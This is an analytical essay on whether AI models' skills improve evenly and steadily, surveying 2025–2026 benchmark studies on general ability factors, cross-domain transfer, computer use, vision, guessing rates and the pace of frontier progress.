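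Models released in the same month still differ in size, and bigger ones tend to be better at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor appeared to be a stand-in for model size. It disappeared when Kearns accounted for size separately. Enlarging a model does improve many skills at once, so the factor reflects a real pattern. But a general factor may measure how much developers put into a model rather than a single ability inside it.

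The ADeLe Team, researchers who have built a different way to measure AI, object to using component analysis at all because it can only detect ways in which models differ. If every model in the sample can understand a plain sentence, or if none of them can plan a wedding, that ability won't show up as a component. The results also depend on which models and tests a researcher includes. Earlier studies of language models found one factor or three, and Burnham found two.

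### Deep and contingent worlds

Burnham offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

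Test scores look much the same in both worlds. Suppose a company's model improves at mathematics and law. The company pays for training in both for the first three years, then stops paying for law in the fourth.

| Year | Maths score | Law score in a deep world | Law score in a contingent world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 60 |

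Nobody could use the first three rows to tell the two worlds apart, however many benchmarks they added. The fourth row distinguishes them because the company has trained one skill and not the other. Real companies seldom publish which skills they have not trained.

AI's history has examples of both. AlphaGo was better than any person at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence. Even that isn't conclusive, because developers might buy the data and then find that it helps with everything.

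The two worlds affect Christiano's argument differently. In a deep world, AI would be fairly well-rounded, but one discovery that improved the underlying ability would improve every skill at once, which is the kind of jump Yudkowsky expects. In a contingent world, how even AI's skills are would depend on how developers divide their spending. Overall usefulness would probably rise more smoothly than in a deep world, since breakthroughs in separate skills would come at different times. But Burnham points out that developers would have to pay for every gain, so broad progress would last only as long as the investment did.

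### Training one skill and testing the others

Researchers can create the fourth row of that table by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this by training two versions of an open model with 14 billion weights on the same mathematics problems. They trained one by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer, and the other to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model.

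| Test | Before training | Rewarded for correct maths | Imitating maths solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Both versions became much better at mathematics and science. But imitation made the model worse at programming and far worse at following instructions, while reinforcement learning did not. The researchers also tested more than 20 existing models and found that most of those that were good at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning again did better. They also found that reinforcement learning changed the models' internal workings less than imitation did.

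Training on checkable mathematics can improve other skills, but by very different amounts. The model gained 27 points in mathematics, 11 in programming and less than one point in following instructions. Some of the gains may come from the model learning to answer questions at all, since it started as a base model.

The important question for the worry about proxies is whether training on checkable tasks improves work that no program can check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small base model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on mathematics, rewarding each correct answer, and another on open-ended conversation, scoring its replies with a *reward model* trained to predict which answers people prefer.

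The two copies ended up almost equally good at checkable tasks but differed widely in conversation. Mathematics scores rose from 71.6 to 79.8 with mathematics training and to 79.2 with conversation training, and scores on a coding test rose from 58.5 to about 82 or 83 with either. On a conversation test where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a rival's, the original model won 4 per cent of the time, the copy trained on mathematics 30 per cent and the copy trained on conversation 61 per cent. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions also won only 30 per cent, so more of the same training probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

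This result supports both sides to some extent. Mathematics training improved conversation considerably, which wouldn't happen if progress were strictly contingent, but it improved conversation much less than direct training did. The result also counts against the idea that developers need automatic checks to make progress, because a model trained on predicted human preferences got better at mathematics without being shown correct answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already contain some knowledge of what correct reasoning looks like.

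Other experiments found that transfer depends heavily on the subject. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared six subjects. Mathematics, code and science benefited considerably from training on the other subjects, but logic, simulation and working with tables mostly needed training of their own. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained on logic problems reached about 97 per cent on a logic test, while models trained on other subjects mostly levelled off at around 30 per cent. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that practice at puzzles helped with mathematics but not with coding. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that mathematics was the most helpful subject to train on, and that writing database queries gained least from training on other subjects.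 *Breaking Barriers* (Hu et al., 2026) concludes that gains carry over inconsistently and can vanish where a subject calls for a different pattern of reasoning.

Two of these studies suggest that some subjects benefit least because they are rare in pretraining text. If they are right, reinforcement learning on mathematics partly draws out skills that a model already had. Current AI would then lie somewhere between Burnham's two worlds, with wide transfer across everything people have written about at length and poor transfer beyond it. However, Huan's and Yin's models had at most 14 billion weights, and the leading models may generalise better.

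### Tests far from the training data

Burnham suggests checking whether scores still follow the general factor on a benchmark that measures something unusual, which developers can't have trained for. This test would work on the leading models too, but people outside the companies don't know what counts as unusual because they haven't seen the training data.

Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) tests whether models can find the best move in each of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI keeps the game's identity secret so that developers can't prepare for the test. Models have improved at the puzzles anyway, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). They are also nearly as good at rebuilding large software packages in rare programming languages as in common ones.

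Tests on a second game at first gave the opposite result. *Earthborne Rangers* is an obscure card-based board game about wilderness exploration. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that leading models hardly improved at it, even though they played repeatedly and took notes. They finished far below an expert who had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. Epoch AI concluded that AI was still fairly limited by what was in its training data.

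That conclusion was soon outdated. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* (2026) reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, the best models have scored above the median person on average. They have also begun to learn from practice. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two.

Probably no company set out to master this particular game, so the improvement is some evidence for the deep world. But a company could have trained its models on similar games. The games and programming tasks also have clear rules for scoring, so results on them are weak evidence about work that is hard to check. In August 2026, Epoch AI still listed why benchmark scores are correlated as an open question.

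### Eighteen scales instead of one

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives models separate scores for mathematics and software, but its method makes both rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The scores can therefore show that one company's models are unusually good at software, but not whether software skills are improving faster than mathematics.

The ADeLe Team's method, published in *Nature* in 2026, avoids this problem because the team chose 18 dimensions in advance, drawing on psychology, instead of deriving the skills from differences between models. The dimensions include logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of several fields and an understanding of other minds. Another, called volume, reflects how long a task would take a person.

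Each dimension has written descriptions of its levels, from 0 to 5 and above. For most kinds of knowledge, level 3 is what people learn in secondary school, level 4 is undergraduate material and level 5 is graduate material or beyond. A language model used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on all 18 dimensions, and people checked a sample of the ratings. A question about the trajectory of a thrown ball might get a 3 for spatial reasoning and a 1 for knowledge of history.

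The researchers measure a model's ability on one dimension using only the questions for which no other dimension has a higher level. They fit a curve to the model's success rates, much as METR does with task lengths, and define its ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model that answers 95 per cent of level 2 questions correctly, 80 per cent at level 3 and 50 per cent at level 4 has an ability of 4. Unlike an ECI score, this number doesn't change when somebody adds another model to the comparison.

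The profiles are good at predicting which questions a model will get right. When the method compared a question that a model had answered correctly with one that it had got wrong, it gave the first a higher chance of success between 73 and 85 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. These results cover the 15 models in the *Nature* paper, on kinds of task that the method had not seen before. The ADeLe Team argue that a single number, such as the ECI or a time horizon, can't explain or predict nearly as much.

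The results also suggest that different skills improve for different reasons. Knowledge scores depend mostly on model size, whereas logical reasoning and social understanding improve when a model reasons at length in writing before it answers. A developer who only made models bigger would therefore get a different mix of skills from one who trained them to reason.

### Ten nearly straight lines

Ability scores now exist for 21 models. In 2026 researchers sorted the 18 dimensions into ten groups and, for each group, plotted the scores of models that had matched or beaten every earlier model against their release dates. Nearly all the trends were straight lines, and the only doubtful one was for attention and scanning, which covers finding relevant details in a lot of material. Scores did not plateau in any group. Volume, which is measured on a logarithmic scale, also rose in a straight line,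 which agrees with METR's time horizons.

This is fairly good evidence that skills have improved together, and it doesn't depend on a general factor. But it doesn't settle why, since ten separately funded efforts could also produce ten rising lines. And the method has several weaknesses:

- The questions and answers are all text, and the models had no tools. Vision and long tasks for agents, where Burnham found that models differ, are missing.
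- No question has a level above 5. The best models now exceed that on every group, so their scores come from extending a curve beyond the hardest questions.
- Some important families of models are missing, including Claude.
- The method handles uneven models badly. If a question needs level 4 mathematics and level 3 chemistry, a model that is brilliant at mathematics and hopeless at chemistry will fail it, and the failure will lower its score for mathematics.

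The last of these matters most here because it probably makes uneven models look more even than they are. Failures caused by the weak skill lower the strong skill's score, but nothing raises the weak skill's score in a similar way.

### Four axes

Another 2026 analysis keeps the ECI's method but gives each model four abilities instead of one. It also includes people, from average adults to committees of experts, as if they were models. A single scale isn't enough, mainly because most people do almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles and hardly better than chance on graduate science, while many models do the reverse.

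The formula resembles the one for the ECI:

expected score = *g* + (1 − *g*) / (1 + e^−(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *a*₃*θ*₃ + *a*₄*θ*₄ − *d*))

Here *g* is the score from guessing, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, the four *θ*s are the model's abilities, and the four *a*s are how much the benchmark depends on each ability. Because the formula adds the abilities together, a strong skill can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires every skill at once, but fitting it didn't produce a stable solution.

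The researchers didn't choose the four abilities in advance, but named each one after the benchmarks that depend on it most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks) and legacy question answering (older tests that models have mostly mastered). Using four abilities instead of one gave much better predictions of scores that the researchers had held back. Part of that improvement probably comes from including people as well as models, so it doesn't show that models by themselves differ in four important ways.

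The data are also thin. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores exist, and they didn't produce a consistent set of abilities on their own. The researchers had to add two assumptions, that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the one before. The second assumption makes this analysis a poor test of whether skills improve together, since a recent model's estimated ability in a skill for which it has no scores rises mostly because of that assumption.

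Where there is enough data, the best models' abilities show no sign of improving more slowly, and agentic capabilities may be improving faster. A single release can also quickly change how models compare with people. The analysis, from late August 2026, put human experts ahead on fluid intelligence, but in September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels in a newer reasoning test. The recent trend in legacy question answering is unknown, because the tests that best define it have no results for models released after mid-2024.

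## Whether the weakest skills are catching up

Two skills can both improve without the weaker one catching up. Suppose an AI agent can do programming tasks that take a person eight hours, but only web tasks that take a person ten minutes, and both lengths double every six months. After a year, it can do 32-hour programming tasks and 40-minute web tasks. The ratio is still 48 to 1, and the difference has grown from less than eight hours to more than 31. But the weakness no longer matters to an employer whose web tasks all take half an hour, because the agent can now do them.

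An AI system's weak skill can reach human level, or the level a job requires, while falling further behind the system's best skills. Evidence that AI has reached human level at something therefore doesn't by itself show that AI's skills are becoming more even.

### Nine benchmarks in 2025

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated models' time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, using published scores and estimates of how long the tasks take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time.

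On science questions, contest mathematics and software, the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer or a web browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which would take just under two years at four months each. If both skills keep improving at the same pace, computer use will reach each level about two years after software does and will never catch up.

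Driving was improving much more slowly. Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double, and in that time a skill that doubles every four months improves 32-fold. Driving would therefore have fallen behind by a factor of 16. (The natural measure for driving is the time between failures rather than the length of a task, so it makes sense to compare the growth rates but not the horizons themselves.)

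METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, which counts against the idea that AI's weak skills aren't improving. But it examined only a few weak skills, and its estimates for computer use were especially rough. AI's weakest skills may also be ones that nobody has measured. People may prefer to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, and METR points out that the benchmarks it used leave out most of the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

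### Computer use and driving since then

AI has caught up with people at using computers for short tasks. The original OSWorld benchmark consists of desktop tasks with a median length of about two minutes, and people completed about 72 per cent of them. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5 per cent on a revised version.

That figure comes from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), in which the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators introduced a much harder test of 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the company's policy, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank records and looking up an employee's details in an old report. An email that changes the claim can arrive while the agent is working, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

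Claude Opus 4.8 did best, earning 54.8 per cent of the available points but fully completing only 20.6 per cent of the tasks. Two other leading models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, completed 20 to 24 per cent of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take longer than 163 minutes.

These results give a rough idea of the gap in the first half of 2026. Leading agents usually succeeded at two-minute desktop tasks and usually failed at tasks somewhat shorter than 45 minutes, so their horizon was probably in between. METR's corrected estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's software horizon, published in March, was about 12 hours. The software horizon was therefore about 16 to 360 times as long, a range that includes the original 40 to 100. Computer use had improved a great deal, but its gap with software hadn't clearly narrowed. The comparison also somewhat understates computer-use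 ability, because an agent had to pass an average of 27 checks to complete an OSWorld 2.0 task.

The reasons for failure had changed, too. OSWorld had found that inaccurate mouse clicks played a part in 75 per cent of the failures it examined. On the new test, agents handled the mouse and keyboard well enough, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived halfway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. No model spent more than about 7 per cent of its effort on recovering from mistakes. Developers had largely fixed one weakness, and a harder test then exposed others that had hardly mattered when tasks took two minutes.

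Computer use has improved quickly since June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model released in September scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best score rose by about 18 points in three months if these figures include partial credit, or by 52 if they count only fully completed tasks. Computer use may well have gained on software over the summer, but the ratio between them is now hard to calculate because METR considers its software measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

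METR's figures for driving stop in mid-2025. At the rate METR found, self-driving would have improved by a factor of about 1.8 by December 2026. The best AI time horizon on software tasks rose more than fivefold in about six months, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Unless progress in driving has sped up enormously, the gap between the two skills has widened. This doesn't show whether the cars drive better than people, which depends on how often people fail.

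### A single number for jaggedness

Ideally there would be one measure of how uneven a model is, so that anyone could see whether unevenness was falling. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed one in January.

Their method first expresses each of a model's scores as a distance from the human average, measured in standard deviations, so that 0 is an average person and 2 is better than about 98 per cent of people. It then cuts off extreme values at a limit *C*, for which they suggest 3:

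*z* = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation, limited to between −*C* and *C*

The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of these numbers across all *N* skills:

*J* = √( (1/*N*) × Σ(*z*ᵢ − average *z*)² )

A model that is equally far above or below people at everything has an index of 0. People are uneven too, but the index compares the model with the human average on each task, so a model with the usual human mix of strengths and weaknesses also scores 0.

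Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two tests and two Google models. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations from the human average.

| | Human average | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics, out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (+1.99) | 14.25 (+2.29) |
| Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (−1.02) | 75% (+0.47) |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

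With only two skills, the index is half the difference between them. Both skills improved, but the weaker one improved more, so the index fell.

Morris and colleagues offer this as a worked example rather than a finding, and two tests are too few to support a strong conclusion. The human averages also come from different kinds of people, since those who sit the mathematics contest are unusually good at mathematics. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would be much further ahead in mathematics, and the index might be higher.

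Another problem is that both tests have a maximum score. Full marks would put a model 2.50 standard deviations above the average in mathematics and 1.57 above it on the puzzles. A model with full marks on both would therefore have an index of 0.47, even if it could prove theorems that no mathematician can. Gemini 3 Pro had hardly any room left to improve its score in mathematics but plenty on the puzzles. On tests like these, the index will tend to fall as models improve, whether or not their abilities are evening out.

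The limit of 3 can have the same effect even if the tests have no maximum. Suppose a model's best skill rises from 2.5 to 10 standard deviations above people, while its worst rises from 0 to 1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best skill | 2.5 | 10 |
| Worst skill | 0 | 1 |
| Index with the limit of 3 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Index without a limit | 1.25 | 4.5 |

The best skill has pulled far ahead of the worst, and yet the index reports that the model has become smoother.

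Morris and colleagues have a good reason for the ceiling. Without it, a single skill such as multiplying large numbers could dominate the index, and a task that no person can do could make it infinite. They admit that the ceiling is "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest tying it to the top 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of people. That would make the index easier to interpret, but it would still leave out everything above the ceiling, where a growing share of AI's abilities now lie.

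Reporting the lowest score and the unlimited spread separately would be more informative than averaging them into one number. In the invented example, the lowest score rises from 0 to 1, so the weakest skill has moved well above the average person's level. The spread rises from 1.25 to 4.5, so the weakest skill has also fallen further behind the model's best skill.

### Questions that people find easy

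Another approach is to look for simple things that models still get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this in November with 544 questions. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The researchers, who work at Google, wrote questions that need no expertise and that a leading model would look absurd getting wrong. They kept a question only if at least one model in a panel from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then wrote close variants, such as the same puzzle with different names or colours, to make 136 groups of four. At least three out of four people had to solve the original question in each group.

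The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure, the chance that a model gets a whole group of four questions right when it answers each one four times. On this measure the same models averaged 86 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92 per cent.

Some of that drop follows from arithmetic. If a model is right 97.8 per cent of the time, as GPT-6.2 Astra was, and its errors fall at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that because most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong every time.

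The study doesn't show that models are less reliable than people at easy things. On the original questions in the final set, individual people were right 90.8 per cent of the time, working without a calculator and taking about a minute. The best models scored higher than that on a single try. Nobody asked people to answer all the variants several times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 per cent. If people made errors at random at the observed rate, a person would get all the questions in a group of four right only about 68 per cent of the time.

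The study does show that different questions are hard for models and for people. People did worst on rule-following, arithmetic and reasoning, and best on questions about pictures, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. About 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects.

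Longer reasoning hardly helped with vision. When the researchers let Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer, its score on the strict measure rose from 55 to 98 per cent for mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67 to 70 per cent for vision, where a model that has misread the picture is reasoning from the wrong facts.

Vision is improving quickly all the same. The results include successive versions of two leading models, and these are their scores on the strict measure:

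| Model | Mathematics and rule-following | Vision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 73.9% | 18.6 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% | 8.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 30.5% | 40.3 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% | 20.9 points |

In both cases the gap roughly halved, and OpenAI's two versions came out only about two months apart. But scores can't go above 100 per cent, so the stronger skill had less room to rise. Measured by the percentage fall in failures, vision is roughly keeping pace with the models' stronger skills rather than catching up. OpenAI's newer model had 62 per cent fewer failures than its predecessor in vision and 77 per cent fewer in mathematics and rule-following. Anthropic's had 46 per cent fewer in vision and 43 per cent fewer in the stronger skill. Each score could also be off by several points or more, because each category has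 only about 40 or 50 groups of questions.

Harder visual work is further from solved. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes results from GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents. In November the best scores were still about 33 per cent. Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4 per cent at its second-highest reasoning setting and 28.0 per cent at its highest, so more reasoning didn't help here either.

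### Famous theorems and coffee mugs

In the same few months, AI solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. Kelly and colleagues cite both results to show how strange it is that leading models still miscount objects in a picture.

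The contrast is real, but it combines the difference between mathematics and vision with the difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time. Someone who wants a proof can let a model fail a thousand times, as long as a proof checker accepts one attempt. Kelly and colleagues' strict measure counts even one wrong answer in 16 as a failure. When at least one right answer in 16 was enough, the best models scored 100 per cent on the easy questions as well.

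For the same reason, the solved problems don't show that models do ordinary mathematics without mistakes. A fair comparison would hold mathematics and vision to the same standard. The exam does this for simple questions, on which the best model's scores for the two skills differ by about eight points. That gap is much smaller than a comparison of advanced mathematics with simple visual tasks would suggest, although the exam can't measure how far mathematical ability extends beyond simple questions.

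### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Computer use and vision have been weak in every developer's models, which suggests that they are hard for current AI in general. Other weaknesses, such as guessing instead of declining to answer, depend much more on which developer made the model.

Artificial Analysis tests this with factual questions on many subjects. A model's "hallucination rate" is how often it gives a wrong answer, instead of admitting that it doesn't know, when it can't answer a question correctly. Artificial Analysis published the October figures in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

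| Model | Developer | Reported in 2026 | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11 per cent of the rest, or about 5 in every 100 questions. A model with the same knowledge but GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate would guess wrongly on about 25 in every 100.

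General ability doesn't explain how often a model guesses. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 are within a point of each other on Artificial Analysis' overall index, but one guesses more than four times as often as the other. Newer models don't reliably guess less, either. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the overall index, but its guessing rate was 59 per cent, up from 50 for GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher for knowledge than Gemini 4 Argon and also guessed more.

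Google's results show that a leading model can have a low guessing rate, so other models' high rates probably reflect what their developers have chosen to work on. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's large improvement to fewer hallucinations. Google made this progress in one generation, so its rivals presumably could too if they cared enough about it.

Developers may have reasons not to push the guessing rate as low as possible. A model that refused every question would have a guessing rate of zero but be useless, and one that is too cautious will sometimes withhold a correct answer. On a test with no penalty for wrong answers, guessing can only raise the score. Users' needs also differ, since someone looking for ideas may prefer a model that guesses, while a pharmacist checking a dose would much rather it declined to answer when unsure.

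## Whether progress on the targeted skills has been steady

Christiano expects steady progress only in the skills developers select for. Developers train models heavily in programming and mathematics, so these are good places to look for it. Erratic progress in these skills would seriously weaken his argument, regardless of progress in vision or driving.

### One line or two

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests whether AI progress has sped up, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems.

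The researchers compared eight ways of drawing the trend. Three used straight lines: a single line, a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for all others), and a line that could bend once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five were curves that keep getting steeper, including a hyperbola, the shape Christiano expects for world output.

A flexible curve can fit past scores very well and still predict badly, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. For the ECI, they fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far off each curve's predictions were over the next six months. They repeated this, adding one model at a time, until the data ran out.

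On three of the four measures, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models started above the older trend and then improved two to three times as fast. This held when the researchers prepared the data in other ways, including one that stops frequent releases from looking like faster progress. But some of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so it isn't clear whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. The researchers also knew about reasoning models when they chose the candidates, which gave the pair of lines some advantage.

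METR's time horizons show a similar change. They doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days counting from 2023 and every 89 days counting from 2024. The exact figures depend on the tasks. With METR's older set, the doubling times from 2023 and 2024 were 165 and 109 days. The newer set raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same.

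According to Epoch AI's September update of the ECI, record-setting models gained about 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared and 14 points a year afterwards. The slower rate is an average of two very different years. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and nearly a year later the best model was only 0.3 points ahead. Over the following year, models without reasoning gained another 11 points. The faster pace may therefore have begun some months before the first reasoning model, though the early scores are uncertain by several points.

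So progress per year hasn't been constant since 2023, even on scales where exponential growth is a straight line. That doesn't refute Christiano if he meant equal gains for each doubling of computing power. Developers began using much more computing power for reinforcement learning, and for letting models reason before they answer, at about the time progress sped up. Epoch AI's test measures progress over time, so it can't show whether each doubling now produces a larger gain than it used to.

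### The benchmark that didn't speed up

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted progress best. Epoch AI suggests that the format may be the reason, since a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on this kind of work in their recent training. If that's right, WeirdML is a rough comparison case, because progress kept its old pace on a skill developers weren't targeting while it sped up on the skills they were.

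The comparison is rough because WeirdML is still an automatically marked programming test, which is much closer to what developers train on than a skill like business strategy. Epoch AI also came up with the explanation after seeing the result.

A bigger problem is that WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. Suppose models really improve by 6 points a year, and five models spread evenly over one year each score about 3 points above or below that trend. The measured rate could easily be anywhere from −2 to 14 points a year, so researchers could miss a doubling of the rate.

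The three measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### How big a jump reasoning models were

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, scored 136.6 on the ECI in September 2024. The previous record was 130.0, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. Epoch AI gives a rate of 6 points a year for models without reasoning, so this gain equalled about a year of progress. It took less than three months, and by AI Impacts' method it would count as a jump of nearly ten months.

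That rate includes some models that came out after o1-mini. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by only about 3 points a year, and at that rate the jump equals about two years of progress. Starting from GPT-3.5 would probably make it equal to fewer years, since GPT-4 was itself a big advance. All these figures are rough, because o1-mini's true score could be from about 133 to 138.

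A jump of one or two years matters a lot in such a fast-moving field, but it is far smaller than the ten-year jumps AI Impacts looked for in other technologies. It also fits Christiano's view that the first version of a new method is usually not much better than what already exists. Less than six weeks after o1-mini, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came within about two points of it without using the method. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model that scored 139.7. Most of the gains came later, as the record rose from 137 to 162 over the next 21 months.

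Reasoning did make the trend steeper, as Ngo would expect of an idea that complements computing power. But the benefit came over many releases rather than in the single late jump he worried about, perhaps because developers needed time to collect enough checkable tasks and expand the training.

Since then, progress on the ECI has been quite smooth. Thirteen reasoning models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. The one furthest above the trend was about six weeks ahead of it, and the one furthest below was about eight weeks behind. (Epoch AI fitted the line to these same models, so some of this closeness is automatic.)

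A rate measured over only a few months can still be misleading. The record rose at 18 points a year from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which looks like another speed-up. But no model beat Fable 5 that summer, so the rate from October to the end of August was just under 14 points a year.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known candidate for a more recent jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners because of its cybersecurity skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier.

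Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of the ECI, which uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To check whether progress has sped up, it picks a past model as the breakpoint, fits one line to its record-setting models before it and another to those after, and divides the second slope by the first. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (a ratio of 1.86), and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6 (a ratio of 4.28).

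The ratio varies so much because the second line covers very little time. Suppose a company's models gain one point a month, and then a new model arrives two months after the last one and scores seven points higher. The rate appears to have risen to 3.5 points a month. If the company had released the same model two months later, the rate would have appeared to rise to only 1.75.

The model's distance above the earlier trend is more informative. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, Anthropic estimated that the trend was about 13.6 points a year and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, equivalent to about five months of extra progress. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the trend, which is within the margin of error.

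There are several possible explanations:

- **A larger model.** In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd points out that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it is about five times as large. This would explain why Opus 4.7 fell back towards the trend. Anthropic couldn't keep increasing the size of its models that fast.
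- **Catching up.** Anthropic had been behind. On Epoch AI's public index, Opus 4.5 was nearly four months behind the trend for the best models from any company, and Opus 4.6 about two months behind.
- **AI help with research.** Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributes the gains it can identify to human research, but it keeps the details secret. Its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which Anthropic thinks would less than double the overall pace of progress. In any case, only earlier and weaker models could have helped to build it.
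- **Chance.** Anthropic fitted the earlier trend to only eight models, and few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

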